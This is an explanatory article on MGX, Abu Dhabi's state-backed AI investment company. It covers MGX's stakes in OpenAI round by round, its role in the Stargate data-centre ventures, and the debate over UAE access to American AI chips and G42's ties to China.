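# MGX's investments in OpenAI and the debate over Gulf money in a frontier AI lab

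## What MGX is and why OpenAI turned to Abu Dhabi for money

MGX is a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), that buys stakes in artificial intelligence companies. It first invested in OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, in October 2024, and did so again in 2025. In January 2025, OpenAI named MGX an equity partner in Stargate, a venture to build data centres in the United States.

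OpenAI is a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. The US government treats such models, and the chips that run them, as a matter of national security, so a foreign state's investment in OpenAI raised questions that an ordinary fund's investment would not have. The answers depend largely on who runs MGX and on OpenAI's rules about who appoints its directors.

### Who owns and runs MGX

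Abu Dhabi unveiled MGX on 11 March 2024. The launch announcement, G42's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, lists MGX's fields as AI infrastructure (such as data centres), semiconductors, and AI models and applications. The idea for MGX dates from 2023, soon after ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its founding partners are Mubadala and G42, both from Abu Dhabi. Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund, which invests the emirate's public money for profit, and it holds about $385 billion, according to Dina's *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026). G42 is an AI and cloud-computing company founded in 2018.

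Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs the board. The vice-chair is Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and the chief executive is Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, who came from Mubadala's direct-investment arm. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Jassem Al Zaabi, who was vice-chairman of the UAE's central bank when MGX launched, also have seats. Sheikh Tahnoon and Al Idrissi still held their posts in October 2026, when the board met for the third time that year, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026). The members reviewed revenue growth at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and both companies' preparations for a possible stock-market listing.

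Sheikh Tahnoon, a brother of the UAE's president, has been national security adviser since 2016 and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since 2023. He chairs both MGX and G42. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* says he also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (a sovereign wealth fund with over $1 trillion), the country's largest bank and the conglomerate International Holding Company. Time puts the whole empire at $1.5 trillion. He also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which announced the creation of MGX. The Abu Dhabi Media Office says the council develops the emirate's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment.

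One official therefore has a role in the investment, technology and security sides of the UAE's dealings with American AI companies. An OpenAI executive who meets him is meeting an investor, the chairman of a business partner and the head of a foreign state's security policy, and cannot tell from his titles which role he is speaking in. Such overlapping posts are common among members of Gulf ruling families and are not evidence of misuse, but they do mean that MGX lacks a private fund's distance from government.

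MGX's first money came from Abu Dhabi's government. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg, in a story The Edge Malaysia carried on the day of the launch, that MGX would use this new capital for its own deals, while Mubadala and G42 would keep their existing portfolios. They thought MGX's assets could pass $100 billion within a few years, and in February 2026 Bloomberg still described it as racing towards that target. Semafor reported that MGX aimed to complete about $10 billion of deals a year.

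MGX raised money from outside investors in 2026. Reddy reported in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad that MGX Fund I had raised $49 billion, against a target of $45 billion, from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, and had already invested in 14 companies. Sergie (2026), in *Abu Dhabi’s ADGM now holds more than $100B in AI money*, dates the closing to July. Dina lists regional sovereign wealth funds, global pension funds and large institutions among the backers, and says the emirate had never before relied on outside investors for such a fund. It is unclear how much of the $49 billion came from outside Abu Dhabi, since "regional sovereign wealth funds" could include the emirate's own.

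MGX first invested in OpenAI almost two years before the fund closed. At the time, Abu Dhabi's government was MGX's only reported source of money, so the first investment very likely came from the emirate's public funds. MGX has since taken money from other investors, which brings new obligations. Al Bayan reported that at the October 2026 meeting, the board discussed using some of MGX's holdings to return cash to investors early.

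### Why a frontier lab needs billions from outside

Training a frontier model requires running many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months before the model earns anything. Once it is on sale, every answer also uses computing time, so costs rise with use. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of about $3.7 billion. Costs have since risen steeply across the industry. By mid-2026 Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, on computing power, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

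Few investors can provide that much money. Microsoft had committed roughly $13 billion to OpenAI by 2024, much of it as credit for Microsoft's cloud service. Venture capital funds, the usual backers of young companies, rarely have more than a few billion dollars to spread over all their investments. That leaves big technology companies (which may also be competitors), a few very large investors such as Japan's SoftBank, and sovereign wealth funds, of which the Gulf's are among the richest. According to Semafor, Anthropic at first ruled out money from the region on national security and moral grounds, then backtracked. MGX now has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

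How an investor buys in determines whether the lab gets any money at all:

- In a **primary round**, a company sells new shares, or notes that can later turn into shares, and the money goes to the company.
- In a **secondary sale**, existing holders such as employees sell shares they already own, and the money goes to them and not to the company.
- The **post-money valuation** is the value that a funding round puts on the company, counting the new money.

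An investor who pays $1 billion for new shares at a post-money valuation of $100 billion owns 1% of the company. When a lab sells new shares in a primary round, it can spend the proceeds on chips. In a secondary sale, the investor buys shares from existing shareholders, and the lab receives no money.

### Who controls OpenAI

A large investment in OpenAI does not by itself give the investor a vote, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Its founders set it up in 2015 to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. Donations totalled only about $130 million, far too little for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a "capped-profit" company beneath it. Investors in that company could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, set at 100 times for the first backers. Anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit.

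The nonprofit's board governed the whole structure and chose its own new members. Investors, including Microsoft, by far the largest, had no vote. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, without consulting investors. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Three of the four directors who had voted him out gave up their seats. The board had legal control, but that control was weaker in practice once the people who supplied OpenAI's labour and money were ready to leave.

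MGX first invested while OpenAI still had its capped-profit structure, which OpenAI replaced on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Investors received ordinary stock with no cap on returns. The Foundation then held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and all other investors, including MGX, shared the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. Any later issue of new shares lowers the existing holders' percentages.

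Regardless of those percentages, the Foundation alone appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation, and it can also remove them. No investor's shareholding, not even Microsoft's 27%, carries the right to appoint a director. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.

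### From a partnership with G42 to talks with MGX

OpenAI's public dealings with Abu Dhabi began with a sales partnership. In October 2023 G42 announced that it would work with OpenAI to bring OpenAI's models to finance, energy, healthcare and public services in the UAE and the wider region. G42 would build the products and prioritise its data-centre capacity for running OpenAI's models for local users on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The two companies announced no share purchase, but G42's sister company MGX became an investor in OpenAI a year later.

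Talks about money soon followed, and by the end of 2023 Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI and G42 were discussing funding for a new chip venture. Altman believed that a shortage of AI chips would hold back everything else OpenAI wanted to do, and that the world needed many more factories to make them. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking as much as $7 trillion, though Altman later denied ever naming that sum. The newspaper also reported that he had discussed the project with Sheikh Tahnoon and with Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary. He needed both Abu Dhabi's capital and Washington's consent, since a network of chip plants partly owned by a foreign state could hardly go ahead against the US government's wishes.

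That same month Altman spoke by video link to the World Governments Summit in Dubai and suggested that the UAE could serve as the world's "regulatory sandbox" for AI. A regulatory sandbox is a place where companies try out new technology under provisional rules, so that officials can see what works before they write permanent ones. There is a serious case for the idea, since legislators find it hard to regulate systems that nobody has used yet. The suggestion was also convenient for Altman, who was seeking money from the UAE government. Critics might understandably connect the two because of the timing, but no public evidence links the remark to the fundraising.

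In March 2024, within days of MGX's launch, the Financial Times reported that the company was in early talks to back Altman's chip venture. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had, for the time being, dropped its plan for a network of factories because of the cost and time required. By then MGX had invested in OpenAI itself.

### Washington's worry about G42 and China

Throughout these months the US government had doubts about G42. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Biden administration officials had pushed the company to cut its ties with Chinese firms such as Huawei, which was under US sanctions and had provided some of G42's technology infrastructure. According to Fortune's (2023) account of the story, the CIA had also issued a classified report on Peng Xiao. US officials feared that American chips and know-how sold to Abu Dhabi would reach China.

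In February 2024, Xiao told Bloomberg that G42 was reducing its presence in China and would invest in the United States and other markets where its main AI partners operate. A Wall Street Journal investigation into a CIA officer named Jonny Gannon, published in July 2026, gave more detail about how this happened. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, the agency sent him to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether the US could trust G42 with advanced technology, and he ended up helping the UAE address Washington's concerns. In Outlook India's retelling, he spent several months advising Sheikh Tahnoon on what G42 would have to do, and the company removed Chinese technology from its systems. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, toured G42's headquarters and was satisfied.

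G42 was rewarded in April 2024, when Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in the company for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other key systems to Azure. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" with binding commitments on security and compliance with US trade law. The US and UAE governments were closely consulted on the text but were not parties to the agreement. This gave Washington a say in the terms but left much of the day-to-day enforcement to Microsoft, which had $1.5 billion at stake.

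The deal was directly relevant to OpenAI because Microsoft, its largest investor and main cloud supplier, now owned part of G42, whose chairman also chaired MGX. Anyone who objected to Abu Dhabi as a partner for American AI would have to explain why Microsoft's arrangement, which US officials had helped shape, was acceptable and OpenAI's was not.

Doubts about the promise on China have persisted. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that G42 had reportedly tried to obscure its links to Beijing by moving its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi firm that Sheikh Tahnoon oversaw, had taken over management of G42's China-focused fund. The staff also cited reports that US intelligence had caught G42 supplying American technology that helped improve Chinese missiles. The staff opposed the Trump administration's policy towards the UAE and relied on press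 reports for both charges. The charge about the fund is harder to dismiss, because moving the Chinese assets between two of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies would take them off G42's books but leave them under his oversight.

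## How MGX bought into OpenAI, round by round

MGX has bought into OpenAI at least four times since October 2024, at valuations that rose from $157 billion to $852 billion. In late 2026 the press also reported that MGX was backing a fifth deal, which OpenAI was still struggling to fill at the start of December. Neither company has disclosed how much MGX paid in any of these deals. The size and price of each deal are public, but they only put rough limits on MGX's holding.

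| Date | Type | Size and valuation | Lead | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Primary | $6.6bn at $157bn, post-money | Thrive Capital | OpenAI |
| March 2025 onwards | Primary | Up to $40bn at $300bn, post-money | SoftBank | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Secondary | $6.6bn at $500bn | None named | Current and former employees |
| March 2026 | Primary | $122bn at $852bn, post-money | SoftBank, with MGX among the co-leads | OpenAI |
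| October 2026, still open in December | Primary | Up to $20bn at $1.25tn, before the new money | UAE investors and Coatue, as reported in October | OpenAI |

### October 2024: the first purchase

OpenAI announced on 2 October 2024 that it had raised $6.6 billion. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital led the round with $1.3 billion, according to *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in funds at $157-billion valuation*, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times. Microsoft put in about $750 million, Tiger Global $350 million and Altimeter at least $250 million. The story also names MGX but gives no amount. O'Brien (2024), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding*, also lists MGX among the backers and notes that nobody had disclosed what each one paid. OpenAI did not even publish the investors' names, as Mathews (2024) pointed out in *IT'S OFFICIAL*.

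The four known cheques total about $2.65 billion, which leaves just under $4 billion for the other investors, including MGX, SoftBank, Nvidia, Khosla Ventures, Fidelity and ARK Invest. The lead investor usually writes the largest cheque, so MGX probably paid less than the $1.3 billion from Thrive, which led the round.

MGX bought in at a high price. Earlier that year, OpenAI's employees had sold shares at a valuation of about $80 billion. Mathews calculated that the new price was 13 times the revenue OpenAI projected for 2025, compared with 5.3 times for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

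Reuters reported that investors initially bought convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when a stated event happens. Here the event was the restructuring that would end the cap on investors' returns. The New York Times, citing documents it had reviewed, reported that the investment would become debt if OpenAI did not complete the restructuring within two years. This is the basis for the widespread statement that investors could reclaim their money. Reuters had also reported a milder possibility, in which the two sides would renegotiate the conversion price. OpenAI has not published the notes, so it is unclear whether repayment would have been automatic or a choice for each investor.

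Two separate news organisations reported that the investment took the form of notes and depended on the restructuring. The terms gave MGX and the other noteholders a claim to money but no vote. They still put pressure on OpenAI, because the company could have owed as much as $6.6 billion in October 2026 if the nonprofit's board had abandoned the restructuring. OpenAI completed the restructuring about eleven months before that deadline, and no investor is known to have asked for its money back.

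### The request not to fund rivals

OpenAI also asked investors in the round not to fund competing start-ups, the Financial Times reported in October 2024. Reuters named five of them: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence (founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever), the search company Perplexity and the business-software company Glean.

Within twelve weeks of investing in OpenAI, MGX had also invested in xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, was suing OpenAI at the time. xAI listed MGX among the participants in a $6 billion round it announced on 23 December 2024. In February 2026 MGX co-led a $30 billion round in Anthropic that valued the company at $380 billion. Semafor later reported that the UAE had increased its stake in Anthropic ahead of the company's stock-market listing.

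MGX probably did not break a promise by investing in xAI and Anthropic, because OpenAI had only made a request and there is no evidence that MGX agreed to it. Altman later denied under oath, in Musk's lawsuit, that OpenAI had imposed a blanket ban. He said OpenAI told investors with access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors. It is not public whether OpenAI applied this rule to MGX. If it did, the xAI and Anthropic stakes would have ended MGX's access to that information but not its right to keep investing in OpenAI.

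Fidelity and Nvidia also backed both OpenAI and xAI in the last three months of 2024. OpenAI still accepted MGX as a co-lead of its March 2026 round, a month after the Anthropic deal. Abu Dhabi had evidently decided to buy a stake in every leading American lab that would accept its investment.

### 2025: new shares, then old ones

On 31 March 2025 OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion at a post-money valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank agreed to supply $30 billion and to find co-investors for the other $10 billion. The money would arrive in instalments. SoftBank also said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. This was the second time a large sum had depended on the restructuring.

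Abu Dhabi's official account of MGX's September 2025 board meeting confirms a further investment in OpenAI but gives no amount. MGX very likely invested through SoftBank's round, because OpenAI was then selling new shares through that round and the employee share sale had not yet closed. In that case, MGX's money was part of the co-investors' $10 billion. The New York Times reported that one co-investor, the investment firm Dragoneer, had put in $2.8 billion, which leaves about $7 billion for MGX and the others.

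In the next deal, in October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares at a valuation of $500 billion. The reported buyers were Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, the fund manager T. Rowe Price and MGX. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion. The employees received the money, and OpenAI benefited only indirectly, because staff who can turn shares into cash have less reason to leave or to press for a stock-market listing.

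The 2024 and 2025 deals are easy to confuse because both were worth $6.6 billion and they took place exactly a year apart. Investors paid the money to OpenAI in 2024 for about 4.2% of the company, and to employees in 2025 for about 1.3%. Some outlets wrongly reported that MGX bought all the shares in the 2025 sale. MGX was one of five named buyers, and nobody has published how they divided the shares.

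### March 2026: co-lead of a $122 billion round

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it had raised $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. It named MGX as a co-lead, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the private equity firm TPG, SoftBank, D. E. Shaw Ventures, and accounts that T. Rowe Price advises.

The co-lead title was a promotion for MGX, which had only been listed among the investors eighteen months earlier. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms with the company on behalf of the others, but it doesn't necessarily supply much of the money. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, for a total of $110 billion. Individuals investing through banks supplied about $3 billion more. That leaves roughly $9 billion for the five other co-leads, including MGX, and the remaining investors. *OpenAI reportedly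 raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the number of investors in the round at more than two dozen. MGX supplied only part of that $9 billion, which was about 7% of the round. Co-leading also didn't give MGX a seat on the board, whose members are appointed solely by the OpenAI Foundation.

### Late 2026: Abu Dhabi as the largest backer

Within six months, OpenAI went back to investors for $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion before the new money. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, unusually, OpenAI offered a fixed price and had no lead investor to bargain with. On 5 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that MGX was discussing a syndicate of UAE funds that might invest up to $10 billion, a third of the total. The asset manager BlackRock was also in talks.

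Some investors objected to the fixed price, and by 22 October OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). Investors from the UAE were by then leading the round with Coatue, an American technology investment firm. AI stocks then fell sharply and other investors trimmed their commitments. On 30 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had reduced its target to about $20 billion and that UAE investors, including MGX, would probably be the largest backers. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) adds that the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. Some of Abu Dhabi's investment could therefore return to the Gulf as rent.

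On 6 November investors wired OpenAI about $11 billion, the first part of the round. MGX's role in this part is hard to establish. Bloomberg's sources named Coatue and T. Rowe Price as participants, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. It mentions the UAE consortium only as a participant in the round as a whole. 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, a brief item published the same day, describes a UAE group that includes MGX as the expected largest investor, with a commitment of billions of dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing only hundreds of millions. If those figures are right, Coatue's role as joint leader was mostly nominal and the UAE group was the round's main backer.

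OpenAI expected to collect the rest, up to $9 billion, within weeks. The total secured was still about $11 billion on 1 December, when the Financial Times reported that the company had extended the deadline for investors to commit. One financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

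The October talks led to a smaller deal at a lower price, and at the start of December OpenAI was still waiting for part of the money. The UAE funds appear to have committed billions, but no report confirms that they committed as much as the $10 billion first discussed. It is also unclear whether their money was part of the $11 billion that arrived in November. If it was, OpenAI was waiting for other investors; otherwise, completing the round might depend on Abu Dhabi.

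The revenue figures give little support to the suspicion that the UAE overpaid as a favour when so many others hesitated. In August 2024 OpenAI's revenue was $300 million a month, or $3.6 billion a year, so the $157 billion valuation was about 44 times annual revenue. Deutscher cites a Financial Times report that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion by the end of September 2026, which makes the $1.25 trillion valuation about 25 times revenue, a fall of almost half in the multiple. Investors worried more about how much cash OpenAI would need, since by July it had commitments of more than $665 billion for chips and data centres. An investor with a very long horizon and its own data centres to fill has less reason to worry about that than a fund manager does.

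### How much of OpenAI MGX owns

Each new issue of shares lowers, or dilutes, MGX's percentage stake, but the value of its shares can still rise. For example, suppose MGX had invested $500 million in October 2024 and bought nothing afterwards.

1. At a valuation of $157 billion, $500 million buys 0.32% of OpenAI (0.5 ÷ 157).
2. In the 2025 round, OpenAI issues $40 billion of new shares at $300 billion. The new shareholders own 13.3% of the company, the old ones keep 86.7% of what they had, and MGX's stake falls to 0.28%.
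3. The employee share sale of October 2025 changes nothing, because it creates no new shares.
4. In March 2026 OpenAI issues another $122 billion at $852 billion. The old shareholders keep 85.7% of their stakes, and MGX has about 0.24%.
5. At $852 billion, that stake is worth about $2 billion, four times what MGX paid.

At the price of the November 2026 closing, the same shares would be worth about $3 billion. The real percentages differ from these for several reasons. The restructuring of October 2025 redivided the company among the Foundation, Microsoft and everyone else, and OpenAI regularly grants new shares to employees. Amazon was to pay $35 billion of its contribution to the $122 billion only when certain conditions were met. MGX also bought more shares at least three times.

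The most specific public estimate of MGX's stake comes from a table of OpenAI's shareholders that spread in April 2026. It lists MGX as owning 0.69% of the company, bought for a total of $1.5 billion. That stake would have been worth about $5.9 billion at the March valuation. An outsider reconstructed the table, and for MGX it includes only the 2024 and 2026 rounds. No known regulatory filing or court exhibit supports it.

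Its two figures are also hard to reconcile. If MGX had invested the entire $1.5 billion in 2024, it would have bought 0.96%, which the dilution in the example would have reduced to 0.71%. To end up with 0.69%, MGX would have had to invest about $1.45 billion in 2024, more than Thrive, which led the round. That would have left only about $50 million for March 2026, very little for a co-lead. Either the cost is too low or the percentage is too high, and the table also omits both 2025 purchases. A stake of around 1% or less is plausible, but that is a guess from the sizes of the rounds.

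OpenAI plans to list on the stock market in 2027, but its prospectus could well omit MGX's holding. US rules require a company going public to name the holders of more than 5% of its voting shares, along with its directors and top executives. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, more than MGX raised for its entire first fund.

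## MGX's part in Stargate and the link to chips for the UAE

Besides buying shares in OpenAI, MGX agreed to help pay for the data centres OpenAI needs. On 21 January 2025, the day after his second inauguration, President Donald Trump presented the Stargate joint venture at the White House. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in US data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. It names SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as the initial equity funders, meaning they would provide money in return for part-ownership. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. MGX had no stated role beyond providing capital.

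The joint venture is separate from Stargate UAE, a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi that G42, OpenAI and several partners announced four months later.

### The money promised for the joint venture

The day after the launch, Altman told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion, according to Mascarenhas and Efrati's *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture* in The Information. OpenAI would own 40% of the venture, and a Reuters report in The Edge Malaysia (2025) says Altman's remarks implied the same share for SoftBank. Data Center Dynamics reports that Oracle and MGX were expected to contribute a combined $7 billion. These contributions would total $45 billion, leaving $55 billion of the first $100 billion still to be found. Much of it was to be debt, and Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that SoftBank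 would have to raise it.

How much of the $7 billion was MGX's is unclear. *The Abu Dhabi fund helping bankroll Trump's $100 billion AI plan* (2025), a Bloomberg story in Mint, credits the whole sum to MGX and cites the same report by The Information. UAE Preferred's *MGX Invests in American AI* (2025), a promotional page, goes further and says that MGX "has committed" $7 billion. Oracle and MGX may each have planned to invest $7 billion, and Data Center Dynamics may have misread this as a joint figure. The ownership shares don't show which account is right, because OpenAI's $19 billion would be 42% of a $45 billion total and 37% of a $52 billion total, and Altman could have rounded either to 40%. MGX declined to comment. The safest reading is that MGX planned to invest up to $7 billion.

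### How the joint venture stalled

In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed over the terms of their partnership and that the venture had not yet completed a deal for any data centre. Seven months later it still had no staff and was developing no sites, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which summarises a report by The Information. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had argued about who would do what and how to structure the venture. OpenAI then tried to build data centres alone, but lenders would not finance projects worth billions for a company losing so much money.

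OpenAI went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each. Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, in a partnership worth more than $300 billion over five years. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) OpenAI and Oracle share the cost of delays and overruns, and any savings. In Milam County, Texas, a SoftBank subsidiary develops and owns the data centre, while OpenAI signs a long lease and controls the design. OpenAI also turned to Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and the chipmakers AMD and Cerebras for computing power.

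In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new US sites, three with Oracle and two with SoftBank, and described Stargate as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" (SoftBank, 2025). They put planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts, including the first site in Abilene, Texas, which was already running, and projects with the cloud company CoreWeave. The announcement does not mention MGX. By then, "Stargate" had become a label for a group of separate contracts, none of which needed money from the original joint venture.

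There is little evidence that MGX ever paid into the Stargate venture. Two days after the launch in January 2025, Axios wrote of Oracle and MGX "also having contributed", but that early, the phrase probably just means that they were among the backers. ComSoc Techblog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) calls MGX an existing investor in Stargate but gives no amount or date of payment. No known company filing records a transfer. The venture also had no employees and no construction, so it had little to spend $7 billion on. MGX most likely paid nothing, or a small amount that nobody disclosed.

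### MGX's other data-centre investments

MGX also had a way to invest in American data centres that did not depend on OpenAI. In September 2024 it joined BlackRock and Microsoft in a partnership that aimed to raise $30 billion for data centres and the power plants to supply them. In October 2025 the group, now called the AI Infrastructure Partnership, announced that it would buy the US operator Aligned Data Centers together with MGX and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners. Quartz (2026) puts the price at roughly $40 billion and ranks the purchase among the largest private equity deals ever in digital infrastructure.

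MGX's share of the $40 billion is not public. The deal differs from what the Stargate joint venture promised because the buyers took over a business that already had data centres. The purchase adds to US computing capacity only to the extent that they pay for expansion.

### Stargate UAE and the war with Iran

On 15 May 2025, Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for cloud services there to respond quickly.

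Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of that campus and costs about $30 billion. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it under the plan announced in May 2025. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are the other partners. The announcements describe each company's role but not its ownership stake. MGX is not a named partner, although it shares a chairman with G42. The campus's capacity is for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, which would sell computing time to their customers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models.

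The war that began in February 2026 with US and Israeli strikes on Iran changed the plans for the rest of the campus. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target and showing a map of its supposed location. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran.

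Reuters' sources said the UAE would now probably spread the remaining 4 gigawatts across several locations. Officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for military and other highly sensitive data. The new designs include drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. The sources expected work on the first phase to continue with some added protection, and G42 said the campus was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or whether they would cause delays.

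The partners promised the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE, for 2026. That was still the plan on 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). A press release on 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), also said the 200 megawatts were due by the end of the year. No part of the cluster was known to be working on that date.

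### How the UAE gets American chips

A data centre in Abu Dhabi is of little use for frontier AI without American chips, mostly Nvidia's. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send the most advanced chips to the UAE. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications and can refuse them or attach conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips.

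In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. The United States would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, The Straits Times reports. The UAE also promised strict measures against diversion, the resale or transfer of chips to forbidden users. Both governments said they would strengthen "know your customer" checks, which require cloud providers to establish who is renting their computing power.

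The framework still required licences, and the first ones took months. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies' projects in the UAE, but none for G42. The approval came after Abu Dhabi presented plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. In November Microsoft said it had received licences in September for chips with the computing power of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. Also in November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much newer GB300 chips.

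On 10 July 2026 the US government removed the need for a licence for many recipients. The rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), divides them as follows:

| Recipient in the UAE | Rules for advanced AI chips since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed, but this approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau acts |
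| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| MGX | Licence needed, but the Bureau "intends to favorably review" applications |
| All other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed, unless the Bureau adds them to the approved list |

G42 and Core42 have until the April deadline to become "U.S. companies", after which they would have to apply to stay on the list. The rule does not define the phrase. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. It is unclear whether a minority sale would be enough, or whether G42 would also have to move its headquarters.

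The treatment of MGX is odd because MGX buys stakes in companies and isn't itself known to run data centres in the UAE. The rule gives no reason for the promise and does not mention MGX's shares in OpenAI. Even so, the US government has singled out one of OpenAI's investors by name for easier access to chips.

### Did the UAE's investments buy access to chips?

American officials have openly connected the UAE's investment in the United States with its access to chips. In May 2025 David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the UAE would fund AI infrastructure in the United States "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE", according to ComSoc Techblog. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announces the licence-free access and, in the next sentence, says that the UAE has reaffirmed its commitment to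 "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. Bloomberg reported that American officials approved the October 2025 licences only after the UAE had shown its investment plans.

None of this shows that MGX's purchases of OpenAI shares earned the UAE any chips. The official commitment is to invest in infrastructure, and buying shares adds to American infrastructure only if OpenAI spends the money on it. MGX first invested in OpenAI seven months before the framework existed, under a different US president. It joined the Stargate joint venture four months before the framework, and Abu Dhabi may well have hoped that this would please the new administration, but that is an inference from the timing. If the joint venture was meant to count towards the UAE's commitment, the UAE had to find other projects after it collapsed. Neither the rule nor the Bureau's announcement lists the projects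 that count, or gives an amount, a deadline or a penalty for falling short.

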